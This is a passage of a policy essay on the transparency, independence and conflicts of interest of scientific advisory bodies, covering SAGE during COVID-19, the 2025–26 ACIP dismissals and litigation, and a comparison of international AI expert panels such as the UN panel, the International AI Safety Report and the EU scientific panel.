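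The government named the participants who had given permission on 4 May, released another large set of papers on 5 May, and published the minutes of all SAGE's meetings on 29 May, 128 days after the first meeting. Afterwards it normally published minutes and papers within two weeks of a meeting, unless they concerned national security or a policy that ministers were still considering. In November Vallance told the statistics regulator in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19* that SAGE was publishing every week and had released more than 400 items.

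The UK's devolved governments differed widely in how much they published. The Scottish advisory group published short summaries of its meetings from the start but released no full minutes until November 2020, and nearly all its advisory papers stayed private. Wales published almost everything from May 2020. Northern Ireland did not publish the minutes of its Strategic Intelligence Group or even give them to Executive ministers. Arlene Foster, then First Minister, told the Inquiry that elected representatives should have been entitled to see such minutes. Hallett found no evidence that politicians there had asked for them.

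### The reasons for secrecy

Officials had never released SAGE's minutes before an emergency ended, and they kept to that practice in early 2020. The Cabinet Office, which had to approve any change, was also concerned about security and about confidentiality while ministers considered their options.

Vallance relied on advice from the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government security body, when deciding whether to release the names of SAGE's participants. The advice reflected SAGE's link to COBR, which does not disclose who attends its meetings. Secrecy makes sense in some emergencies, such as the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, when SAGE also advised the government and the attackers might have wanted to know who was helping. But Whitty told MPs in April 2020 that the pandemic was not that kind of emergency, and that neither he nor Vallance objected in principle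 to releasing names. The Science and Technology Committee concluded that the security advice did not justify a delay of more than three months.

Some of the delay was practical, because SAGE's staff were overworked and had to ask each paper's writers for permission to publish it. Officials could avoid most of that work next time by asking scientists to agree to publication when they submit a paper.

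In July 2020, Vallance told a House of Lords committee that SAGE had "definitely made a mistake" in not releasing its minutes and papers quickly, and Whitty also called it an error. Vallance added that the rumours about SAGE had been much "fruitier" than the truth, according to Research Professional News' *Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty say advisory group should have published minutes*. He later told the Inquiry that publication should have begun "from the very beginning", and most SAGE participants would have welcomed that.

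Giving ministers time to think is a stronger reason to delay publication. On 21 September 2020, SAGE put a circuit-breaker lockdown at the top of a list of measures for ministers to consider. The government published the minutes of that meeting on the evening of 12 October, after Prime Minister Boris Johnson had announced a weaker system of local restrictions. The next day Keir Starmer, the leader of the opposition, called for a circuit breaker and cited SAGE's advice. The delay had given Johnson three weeks to decide without that pressure, but Parliament could debate the advice only after he had chosen something else. Ministers may need a few days of privacy to consider an option, but they should not be able to extend that period by taking longer to decide.

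### What outsiders did with the information

Scientists found gaps in SAGE's membership as soon as they saw the list. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to publications of membership of SAGE and related subgroups*, Polly Roy, a virologist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, counted only one participant still doing basic research on viruses. Philip Bath of the University of Nottingham noticed how many people came from London, Oxford and Cambridge, and Derek Hill of University College London saw a lack of expertise in medical devices. Officials received this criticism six weeks after the lockdown began, although they could have had it in February.

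David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, pointed out that the list did not distinguish the group's core members from people who had attended only a few meetings. Readers could tell them apart once the minutes recorded who was present each time.

Publishing evidence lets outsiders check it. Ferguson's team released a version of its computer code in late April 2020, and programmers soon criticised how it was written. Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, then ran the code and by June had reproduced the main results of the team's March report. Some of the criticism was fair, but the results did not depend on the faults that had caused the most alarm.

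In an epidemic moving as fast as COVID-19 was in March 2020, an outsider who found a mistake in a two-week-old paper would usually have been too late to affect the decision. Other modellers could not see the data and reasoning behind SAGE's mistaken doubling time, for example. Evidence papers are therefore the most urgent documents to publish. An advisory body can release them within a day or two, clearly marked as drafts, and this reveals much less about ministers' thinking than releasing the minutes would.

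The government published least about how it used the advice, and even the advisers had little idea. James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, told the Inquiry that its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". His co-chair, Lucy Yardley, said they mostly had to guess which decisions it had affected. Vallance accepted that he and Whitty could have given the sub-groups more feedback.

In January 2021 the Science and Technology Committee asked the government to publish what Vallance and Whitty had told COBR and the Prime Minister. It also asked that future SAGE advice be published within two months of being given or of the policy decision, whichever came later. Publishing on that schedule would be too slow to correct mistakes, but it would let the public hold ministers to account. Publishing SAGE's minutes alone is not enough for this, because readers cannot tell whether a minister who rejected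 the advice had read it, misunderstood it or found a good reason against it.

Hallett argues that transparency builds trust. The best evidence comes from research on vaccines. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 Danes and Americans different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but protected their trust in the health authorities, while vague reassurance reduced trust without making people more willing. If scientific advice works the same way, publishing it may sometimes make a policy less popular in the short term.

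### Independent SAGE

Secrecy also encouraged scientists to set up a rival to SAGE. David King, Chief Scientific Adviser from 2000 to 2007, convened the Independent Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (Independent SAGE) in spring 2020. Susan Michie, who belonged to both SPI-B and Independent SAGE, told the Inquiry that the secrecy around SAGE was the main reason for forming the new group. The Citizens, an activist organisation founded by the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, ran the new group's broadcasts and social media.

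Independent SAGE, a group of about a dozen unpaid scientists, held its first public meeting on 4 May 2020, by coincidence the day the government released the names of SAGE's participants. It lists 62 reports, 50 short statements and 139 live briefings up to December 2023, when it ended most of its work. SAGE offered nothing similar to these briefings, in which a member typically explained the week's data and the scientists then took questions from journalists and the public.

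Its members believe that this openness led to better understanding and better decisions. The group reached a large audience, with more than 85,000 media citations by October 2021, according to Clarke's *BMJ* feature *Covid-19's rebel scientists*. Its effect on decisions is much less clear, and members have described their influence on the government in London as indirect at best.

The official minutes came out only 25 days after the group's first meeting, yet the group continued for another three and a half years. By then its job had changed to recommending policies. From the summer of 2020 it campaigned for "zero Covid", meaning the elimination of the virus from the country. Christina Pagel, one of its mathematicians, said that its advice very rarely diverged from SAGE's. Secrecy is therefore a better explanation for why the group formed than for why it lasted, and earlier publication by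 SAGE might not have prevented a rival from forming.

Critics of Independent SAGE objected most to its name. Ian Boyd, a SAGE participant, thought it had "almost certainly created confusion", and James Wilsdon, who studies research policy, said it made the group sound more authoritative than it was. Vallance later said he had warned the group about this. The overlap in membership probably added to the confusion, because by late 2021 six of the seven members of Independent SAGE's behavioural group also belonged to SPI-B. But the critics didn't estimate how many people had confused the two bodies. A different name would have removed most of the problem without silencing anyone.

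Independent SAGE was not always open about its own disagreements. Allyson Pollock, a public health professor, refused to endorse its reports on face masks and mass testing, and asked to add a note explaining why. The other members objected. Deenan Pillay, who later chaired the group, wrote in an email that highlighting major differences would "significantly reduce our impact". The group did not renew Pollock's membership in September 2020. SAGE's minutes also left out dissent, but a group trying to change policy has an extra motive to appear united. A rival body can give the public information the government withholds, but it is a less reliable source of the full range of scientific opinion.

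### Whether experts speak less freely in public

Some scientists defended SAGE's secrecy. Jennifer Cole, an anthropologist at Royal Holloway, University of London, argued that when the evidence is very uncertain, confidentiality lets experts from different disciplines speak frankly and suggest ideas that may be wrong without worrying that people will blame them in hindsight. She also feared that publicity would discourage the best scientists from joining and might help hostile states find and blackmail members.

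SAGE's published minutes list who attended but seldom attribute opinions to anyone, so participants can raise doubtful ideas without newspapers reporting those ideas as theirs.

The membership of NERVTAG, Britain's committee on respiratory viruses, remained public throughout the pandemic. SPI-M's membership had been public in 2019, but officials had removed it from the government's website by 24 March 2020. If naming members made them much less useful, NERVTAG's work should have suffered, yet Hallett thought both groups performed a vital role. This is only weak evidence against Cole's argument because the two committees did different work.

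American committees are far more open to public scrutiny. A committee under FACA must normally meet in public, accept statements from outsiders and keep minutes that record who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded. An agency may close all or part of a meeting for reasons such as protecting classified information or trade secrets. The two vaccine committees also broadcast their meetings live and voted by name.

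Members of the FDA's and CDC's vaccine advisory committees, VRBPAC and ACIP, were still willing to embarrass the US government. Both committees rejected parts of its booster plan in September 2021. ACIP's members disagreed among themselves and explained their reasons on camera. This is strong evidence that experts can disagree with officials, and with one another, under their own names.

ACIP's members may not have said everything they thought in its public meetings. Its working group on COVID-19 vaccines met in private from April 2020 and brought its analysis to those meetings. FACA's rules on open meetings generally do not cover working groups that report to the full committee, so members could test rough ideas in private first. They were also judging defined proposals, usually with trial data, whereas SAGE in early 2020 often had to guess. Nobody knows how many scientists declined to serve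 because they disliked the publicity.

A better test compares the same committee before and after a rule change. In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that its staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Federal Reserve then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman afterwards. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) analysed the language of the same meetings and found that newer members became more conformist but also prepared more thoroughly, and that the committee seemed to benefit on balance.

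Cole's concern is therefore justified for word-for-word records, even those that stay private for years. It is a much weaker reason to withhold minutes like SAGE's, which summarise a discussion without quoting anyone.

### Abuse of advisers

On the day the government released the names of SAGE's participants, Michael Head of the University of Southampton welcomed the decision but predicted that they would face lobbying and threats. Newspaper photographers later waited outside some advisers' houses, and some reports included details that could identify a home address. Julia Gog, a Cambridge mathematician who took part in SAGE, received abuse from people who seemed to regard scientists as "fair game".

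Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of his deputies, told the Inquiry that people had threatened to cut his family's throats. The police asked the family in the middle of the night to leave home for a few days. Devi Sridhar, who served unpaid on the Scottish advisory group, received death threats and said she did not know whether she would join such a group again.

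Whitty believes that governments should publish scientific advice by default, but he makes a separate case for protecting the names of the scientists who give it. He argues that the harm of naming them may exceed the benefit of openness if publicity endangers them or their families, or makes the best scientists refuse to help, which would make the advice worse.

It is unclear how much of the abuse came from publishing the list. Whitty and Van-Tam were already famous from televised press conferences, and many other targets spoke often to journalists. In a 2021 survey by *Nature*, 15% of 321 scientists who had commented on COVID-19 in the media said they had received death threats. The true share may be lower because respondents chose to take part, but the result suggests that scientists who appear in the media face a serious risk whether or not they advise the government.

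Keeping participants' names secret also offers them limited protection because names leak, as they did in April 2020. A planned release gives participants time to remove their addresses from the internet and warn their families, which a leak does not.

SAGE eventually reached a sensible compromise, naming participants by default but leaving out those who asked not to be named. The Science and Technology Committee wanted a stricter rule for government staff, under which senior officials and political advisers would be named and junior officials identified only by department and job title. Cummings's attendance had caused a row because people suspected him of influencing the scientists, and they would have had less reason to worry about a junior note-taker. When a scientist's name has to stay secret, officials can still publish the scientist's discipline and type of employer, and somebody independent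 can check the scientist's financial interests.

### Recommendation 4 and the government's reply

By the summer of 2020, anyone could read SAGE's papers, but not most of the economic advice that ministers were weighing against them. Economic considerations strongly influenced how the government eased restrictions in England that summer. Hallett thought the secrecy around these considerations could have made people believe that science alone guided ministers.

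Her Recommendation 4 is that the UK and devolved governments should routinely publish technical advice on scientific, economic and social matters at the earliest opportunity in a major emergency, along with the minutes of expert groups. She allows exceptions for good reasons such as national security, personal safety, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege, and accepts that some economic material may be too market-sensitive to publish. Under such a rule, outside economists could have challenged the Treasury's one-sided briefing against a circuit breaker in September 2020.

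In March 2026 the UK Government agreed that clear communication with the public was important. Much of its reply concerned practical guidance for the public, such as a website on preparing for emergencies and health advice for a national power cut. That guidance is useful, but Hallett was asking the government to publish the advice that ministers receive. The government said that the Government Office for Science would "endeavour" to publish SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable. It made no commitment to publish economic or social advice.

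The reply leaves the final choice on publication to "the government of the day", which would consider the nature of the emergency, how mature the advice was and public opinion. The government argued that sharing technical advice about a novel emergency might cause harm. That concern is fair, since a paper on an attack could help the attackers and a very early estimate could cause panic. But public opinion is a poor reason to withhold advice, because ministers could then hide findings that make their policy unpopular. Under this approach, ministers and officials would again have to settle the question during the emergency, when they have the least time. A fixed deadline for publication, with a published reason for each exception, would still let them withhold dangerous material.

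The UK Government's SAGE guidance of December 2024 gives officials similar freedom. The secretariat should publish papers and minutes "as and when appropriate", though some will be exempt because they concern national security, personal information or policy still in development. The guidance does not define when officials may use an unpublished sub-group of security-cleared experts, or set a date for reviewing the secrecy. The government does not have to disclose that such a group exists, so the public could compare a minister's decision with SAGE's minutes without knowing that the minister had followed different advice.

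## Independence from the officials who appoint the advisers

Publishing advice lets the public see when a minister has rejected it, but this is little help if the minister has already chosen advisers who will tell him what he wants to hear. An advisory body is independent if it is protected from three pressures. The officials who appoint its members may dismiss them or choose people for their opinions. Ministers may ignore the body or act without asking it. Drug companies and other private interests may sway members who own their shares or rely on them for research money.

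Ministers are free to reject advice, so the only way to protect an advisory body from being ignored is to require ministers to consult it before they act and to say publicly when they disagree with it.

Scientists can campaign for a policy, as members of Independent SAGE did, and still be independent of ministers. Neutrality doesn't guarantee independence, because an adviser with no opinion on a policy may still soften a finding to keep a post. Advisers can also work closely with ministers and remain independent. Chris Whitty, a health department official, saw ministers constantly, yet he warned the Prime Minister early how deadly a pandemic could be.

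### Northern Ireland's Chief Medical Officer

Michael McBride advised ministers in Northern Ireland and was also a manager in the health department, which put him about as close to government as an adviser can be.

The arrangement had advantages. A manager knows what the health service can do and can act on his own advice without waiting for a colleague to read it. Northern Ireland also has few senior people to share the work, because it is small. But an adviser with managerial duties may have to tell ministers that his own department is failing, for example because it has not built enough testing capacity. Even if he reports this frankly, ministers cannot easily tell whether he has understated the problem. They also had few others to ask in early 2020, while Ian Young was on sick leave.

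Hallett would remove the managerial duties, but she does not propose moving the Chief Medical Officer away from ministers. This seems right, because Whitty's closeness to ministers helped him warn them early, and McBride's difficulty came from sharing responsibility for the policies he was advising on.

### The dismissal of ACIP

The most serious test of independence since the pandemic came in the United States on 27 May 2025, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longstanding critic of vaccines, ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. In the lawsuit that followed, the government did not dispute that it had left ACIP, the CDC's vaccine committee, out of the decision, according to the federal judge's ruling, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026).

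On 9 June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee. He announced eight replacements two days later and appointed more in September and the following January. He also removed representatives of medical organisations from the working groups that prepare ACIP's recommendations, calling these organisations "special interest groups".

The new committee soon changed the recommendations. In June it voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September it stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccines routinely and left the choice to each patient and doctor. In December it voted 8 to 3 to stop routinely recommending hepatitis B vaccines, including the birth dose, for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus, and to leave that choice to parents and doctors. The CDC adopted all three changes. The split vote in December shows that members chosen by one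 secretary did not always agree.

The CDC director is supposed to provide a check on ACIP and can decline to adopt its recommendations. Susan Monarez held the post for about a month before the White House dismissed her in August 2025. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she approve ACIP's recommendations in advance, which he denied.

On 5 January 2026 Jim O'Neill, then acting director of the CDC, cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children from 17 to 11. President Trump had asked for a comparison with other countries' schedules. O'Neill cited discussions with officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark, and acted on the recommendations of the heads of three other federal health agencies. Even the new ACIP had no part in the decision. Rochelle Walensky overruled the committee on boosters in 2021, but only after it had examined the evidence and voted in public.

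### Kennedy's case for starting again

Kennedy argued in the *Wall Street Journal* on the day of the dismissals that conflicts of interest had compromised the committee, that it approved almost any vaccine, and that only replacing every member would restore public trust. His department added that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, so the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028.

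An elected government has a legitimate interest in who advises it, but Kennedy could have filled seats as they became vacant. Committee members' terms often overlap so that no one government can choose a whole committee at once.

Kennedy's evidence on conflicts came from a congressional investigation in 2000. It found that four of the eight members who voted on an early rotavirus vaccine, later withdrawn because it could cause bowel obstruction in infants, had ties to companies developing rival products. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues (2025) found that the share of ACIP members reporting a conflict fell from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Members may not report every conflict, but the trend gives little support for dismissing all 17, and Kennedy did not show that each of them had one.

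### The "fairly balanced" test

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, suspended the appointments of 13 of the new members, every vote they had taken, and the January schedule. The ruling was preliminary, so he had to decide only whether the plaintiffs were likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. He called the question of harm "a close call".

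The ruling did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members. The plaintiffs relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which restricts how an agency composes a committee but does not protect members from dismissal. The act requires the membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee has to perform.

Murphy began with ACIP's function, which is to advise on the use of vaccines. Its charter at the time required expertise in fields such as immunisation practice, vaccine research or vaccine safety, and he compared each member's record with that list. Of the 13 members whose appointments he was considering, he found that six had no relevant expertise on the evidence before him, including a psychiatrist, an emergency doctor and a transplant surgeon. Another three, including a professor of operations management who had published two papers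 on vaccines, had some relevant experience but too little to count as expertise, which left four. Kennedy had appointed two more members in February, after the plaintiffs filed their request, and the judge assumed that they were qualified. At most six of the 15 members therefore had meaningful experience with vaccines.

The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds, citing the short biographies on ACIP's website. Murphy acknowledged that fuller evidence might show more expertise.

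The judge also looked at how Kennedy had chosen the replacements. Appointments to ACIP normally took about two years and involved a public call for candidates, letters of recommendation, checks for conflicts and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy had been in office for less than four months when he named the first replacements. The judge treated the missing steps as further evidence that nobody had tried to balance the committee, and the government had not explained why it skipped them.

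One objection to this reasoning is that a judge should not decide whose opinions count as expert. Murphy asked whether the members had worked in the field, not whether they were right about vaccines. He accepted that agencies can balance a panel in many ways, but in his view, people from outside a field cannot represent the range of opinion within it.

A more careful secretary could probably pass that test by picking 15 experienced vaccine researchers who all shared his doubts. The act also forbids the appointing official from inappropriately influencing a committee's advice, which might cover such a case. The plaintiffs made that argument too, but Murphy did not need to rule on it.

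### Whether the agency may go around the committee

No committee had voted on the January schedule. The government argued that the schedule was only a set of recommendations, and that the health secretary's general power to "assist" and "advise" the states let him change it without ACIP. It also argued that Congress had left such matters to the agency's discretion, so courts could not review them. Murphy asked the government's lawyer whether a court could intervene if the CDC declared measles good for people and sponsored lunches at which they could catch it. The lawyer said this too would be a matter for the agency.

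Murphy rejected these arguments because several laws on insurance and public health programmes refer to ACIP by name. He reasoned that those references would be pointless if the CDC could set the schedule without the committee. The director must therefore at least consider the committee's recommendations first. Murphy left open whether the director may then depart from them, as Walensky did.

ACIP is harder to bypass because its advice has legal force. If its recommendations had no effect on insurance, the argument that Congress required the agency to consult it would have been much weaker. That legal force also gives a secretary a motive to replace the committee's members.

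### The appeal and the new charters

The government appealed on 29 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*. The government's lawyers complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system".

The government challenged only the suspension of the 13 members, not the rulings on the schedule and the votes, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). At the hearing on 6 October, David Barron, the chief judge of the appeals court, doubted that Murphy had explained what authorised him to block the appointments or what harm this would prevent. The government could therefore have its members reinstated while the committee's votes from 2025 stayed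 suspended.

The health department rewrote ACIP's charter in April 2026. The previous version, the CDC's *ACIP Charter*, required members to be authorities on immunisation or vaccines. The new one accepted several other fields, including toxicology, health economics and "recovery from serious vaccine injuries", according to CIDRAP (2026), an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. A lawyer for the paediatricians called the change part of a continued effort to undermine the committee, according to PBS's *The Trump administration just updated rules for CDC’s vaccine advisory panel*.

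The department withdrew that charter in May. Its replacement calls only for a balanced range of scientific, clinical and public health expertise, as Brandstetter Figueroa, Mulholland and Steier (2026) explain in *(Another) New ACIP Charter, More HHS Reshuffling, and a Major New Outbreak*. They note that Kennedy keeps the final say over membership and that the new charter does not specify how often the committee must meet. Another charter, in June, narrowed ACIP's role in recommending vaccines. It lets the secretary select up to 19 voting members for terms of up to four years, according to Drug Topics (2026).

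These changes matter because Murphy had used the old charter to decide what expertise the committee needed. A secretary who can rewrite the charter can loosen the standard a court will use to judge his next appointments. FACA would still require balance, but a judge would have less to measure it against if the charter were vague.

### What the legal remedy achieved

The table shows how long the remedy took.

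| Date | Event | Days after the dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | Kennedy dismisses the 17 members | 0 |
| 11 June 2025 | He announces the first replacements | 2 |
| 5 November 2025 | The plaintiffs add the replacement of ACIP to their lawsuit | 149 |
| 26 January 2026 | They ask for urgent relief | 231 |
| 16 March 2026 | Murphy suspends the appointments and votes | 280 |
| 6 October 2026 | The appeals court hears the case | 484 |

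The court was responsible for only part of the nine-month delay. The plaintiffs sued in July 2025 over the COVID-19 recommendations but did not challenge the new committee until November. Murphy ruled 49 days after they asked for urgent relief. Judges can act faster when a plaintiff asks at once, but seven weeks would be too long in an emergency. In an epidemic that doubled every five days, infections would grow almost 900-fold in that time.

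The ruling also left the country without a working committee. By early October ACIP had cancelled two meetings, and the government's lawyer told the appeals court that the department feared a judge would block any new members too. This fear explains some of the inaction, but Murphy had expressly declined to stop the department from assembling a lawful committee. In November the department was still accepting nominations, with a deadline of 31 December, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). IDSA, the infectious disease society that publishes it, is one of the plaintiffs.

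The harm from the standstill is growing. Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine recommendations are at a standstill* that the FDA approved a new flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults, but the CDC made no recommendation on its use. Walensky listed other unanswered questions at a conference in the autumn, including whether to give babies an extra, earlier dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. Medical societies have published their own guidance, but Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called this a "Band-Aid" and said the societies lacked the resources to replace ACIP. The health insurers' trade association says that, until the end of 2027, its members will still cover the vaccines ACIP recommended before 2025.

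The law was therefore better at undoing the new committee's decisions than at getting new advice to doctors. Undoing those decisions is a considerable benefit for routine childhood vaccines, since the older recommendations rest on decades of evidence. It would help much less with a new disease, because there would be no earlier recommendation to restore.

### SAGE's protection by custom

No statute sets up SAGE, requires its membership to be balanced or obliges ministers to consult it. The Chief Scientific Adviser, a civil servant, decides whom to invite. This puts one official between ministers and the choice of experts, and most of those experts have university jobs that ministers cannot take away. But the protection depends on who holds the post. A compliant Chief Scientific Adviser could stop inviting awkward scientists without dismissing anyone, and critics could not go to court over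 the lack of balance, because SAGE has no statutory balance requirement like FACA's.

In October 2009 Alan Johnson, then British Home Secretary, dismissed David Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs after Nutt argued publicly that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than some illegal drugs. The council has a statutory right to give its view before ministers change drug controls, but this did not protect its chair. Several members resigned in protest, and in 2010 the government published principles in which it promised to respect advisers' academic freedom. The principles are a political commitment, so a minister who breaks them mainly risks embarrassment.

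During the pandemic, ministers could avoid SAGE's advice without replacing any of its members. The Treasury designed Eat Out to Help Out without consulting SAGE, and Johnson heard from outside critics before he put off a second lockdown. An American-style rule on balanced membership would have changed neither decision, though a duty to consult SAGE on measures likely to spread the virus might have changed the first.

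SAGE's informality has one advantage over ACIP's legal protection. If half of SAGE's participants left, the chair could invite others the same day, without a quorum, formal appointments or a judge's approval. A statute for an emergency body could keep that flexibility by specifying who takes over when a court or a minister removes members. For example, the most recent lawful members could serve until new ones are in place.

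### Shares, grants and the knowledge that comes with them

SAGE needed experts on vaccines, drugs and tests, and some of them had worked for the companies that made these products. Vallance ran research and development at the drug company GSK before he became Chief Scientific Adviser in 2018. In September 2020 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that he still held GSK shares worth about £600,000, while the company was developing a vaccine that the government had agreed to buy. The government replied that he had no part in commercial decisions about vaccines. Excluding him from those decisions may well have been enough to prevent any bias, but the public learned about the shares from a newspaper rather than from the government.

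In December 2020 the *BMJ* reported that little was known about the financial interests of the government's COVID-19 advisers, and that officials had often frustrated its attempts to find out more. Later that month, almost 11 months after SAGE's first meeting, the government published a register of SAGE participants' interests. The *BMJ* had not shown that anyone's interests had distorted the advice, but without a register outsiders could not check whether they had. There was little reason for the delay, since participants could have filled in a form when they first attended.

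American rules are stricter. ACIP's members are "special government employees", part-time officials covered by the federal conflict-of-interest law. It is a crime for them to take part in a government matter that affects their own finances, unless they have an exemption or a waiver. The official who appoints an advisory committee member can grant a waiver by certifying in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. ACIP let members who worked on a company's vaccine trials discuss that company's products but not vote on them.

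In December 2020, three of the 14 committee members present did not vote on the Pfizer vaccine because they had worked on studies involving companies that made COVID-19 vaccines, which left 11 to decide. Barring them from the committee altogether would have done more harm, because researchers who run vaccine trials know better than most how a trial can go wrong. Waivers are also risky, because the official who grants them may want a particular result. Publishing each waiver and the reasons for it before the meeting would let outsiders object in time.

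Abstaining works less well for SAGE, which does not vote. A participant with shares in a test manufacturer could influence the consensus by speaking. The chair could ask the participant to present the evidence, answer questions, and then leave while the others agree on their conclusion. The minutes could record who left and why.

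## Expert bodies for AI and what they may do

By the end of 2026, governments could draw on several expert bodies for advice on AI. Evidence panels summarise the available research for policymakers. Testing institutes run their own experiments on AI models, often before the developer releases them. A crisis advisory body for AI would instead answer ministers' questions within days while an emergency was still growing, as SAGE did in 2020.

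The table compares the five main bodies.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Number | What it produces | Whom it advises | Power to demand information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly | 40 | A yearly report and optional briefs | UN member states | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Its chair, with advisers whom governments nominate | About 100 | A full report about once a year, with updates | Governments generally | None |
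| EU scientific panel | European Commission | 60 | Opinions and alerts, on no fixed schedule | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities | Only through the Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK Government, as employer | Staff, not members | Test results and research | Ministers | None, so it relies on agreements with companies |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US Commerce Department, as employer | Staff, not members | Test results and technical guidance | Federal agencies | None, so it relies on agreements with companies |

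### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly resolution that created the UN panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the Secretary-General to recommend 40 people after an open call. The Assembly then appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must declare their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their declarations up to date.

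The first members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They work in universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and their term runs until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

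The panel must write one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It can also write thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary, so it can raise a new danger without waiting for a request. Its two co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year. But the resolution has no procedure for urgent questions, and the panel has no right to demand information from companies or governments. Its remit also excludes military AI, which could be a serious gap if one country used AI to attack another.

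In September 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which proposed the panel, recommended that it produce an annual report, quarterly research digests, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues, especially new risks. The Assembly required only the annual report and made briefs optional.

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' term began. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel's secretariat has to work within existing UN resources, although governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions if they do so publicly. During its 2027–28 session, the Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel's mandate.

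### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK Government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair the report. He and his team published an interim report in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before an international AI summit.

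About 100 experts contributed to each full report, including an advisory panel of nominees from around 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The nominees comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes into the text. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might reduce them, but does not recommend policies. The writers have no right to see companies' unpublished tests, so they depend on published research and on what developers choose to disclose.

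Bengio's team soon found that a yearly report was too slow for the subject. Between the first two full reports, it published two shorter "Key Updates", one in October 2025 on new capabilities and their risks and one in November on safeguards. The team did not need anyone to commission them, but the updates were still summaries of research, and governments had no formal way to ask the team urgent questions.

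The United States supported the first full report but declined to support the second, as *TIME* reported in February 2026. The second was still published because the report does not need governments' approval.

Bengio is also a member of the EU's scientific panel, so a minister who hears the same warning from both bodies should not treat them as wholly separate sources.

### The EU's scientific panel

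The EU's 2024 AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those that power chatbots. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, and a scientific panel advises the office.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's procedures. The Commission chooses up to 60 experts through an open call and appoints them for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no more than three may come from any one of those countries. Qualified candidates who are not appointed go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace members who leave.

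During their term, members cannot work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one if the contract could affect their independence. The Commission must publish their names, CVs and declarations of interest. It may dismiss members who no longer meet the conditions on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation gives it no general power to dismiss the whole panel the way Kennedy dismissed ACIP.

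The European Commission took almost a year to recruit the panel, opening the call on 16 June 2025 and announcing the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). In its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the Commission said the panel would advise the AI Office and national authorities.

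Of the 60 members listed by the European Commission, 49 are nationals of EU countries, Iceland or Norway. The other 11 include two Americans, two Canadians and one Chinese citizen. Most members work in universities. Their specialities include cyberattacks, measuring computing power and evaluating what models can do. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, as chair.

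The AI Office can give the panel tasks, and national regulators can ask for its help through the office. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. Members can also start work on their own initiative, including on a formal warning called a qualified alert. The panel does not have to write an annual report.

### How a qualified alert works

The AI Act and the Commission's regulation together lay down five steps.

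1. The panel needs a reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that the model meets the law's conditions for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are single arithmetical calculations. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing but has equivalent capabilities or impact.

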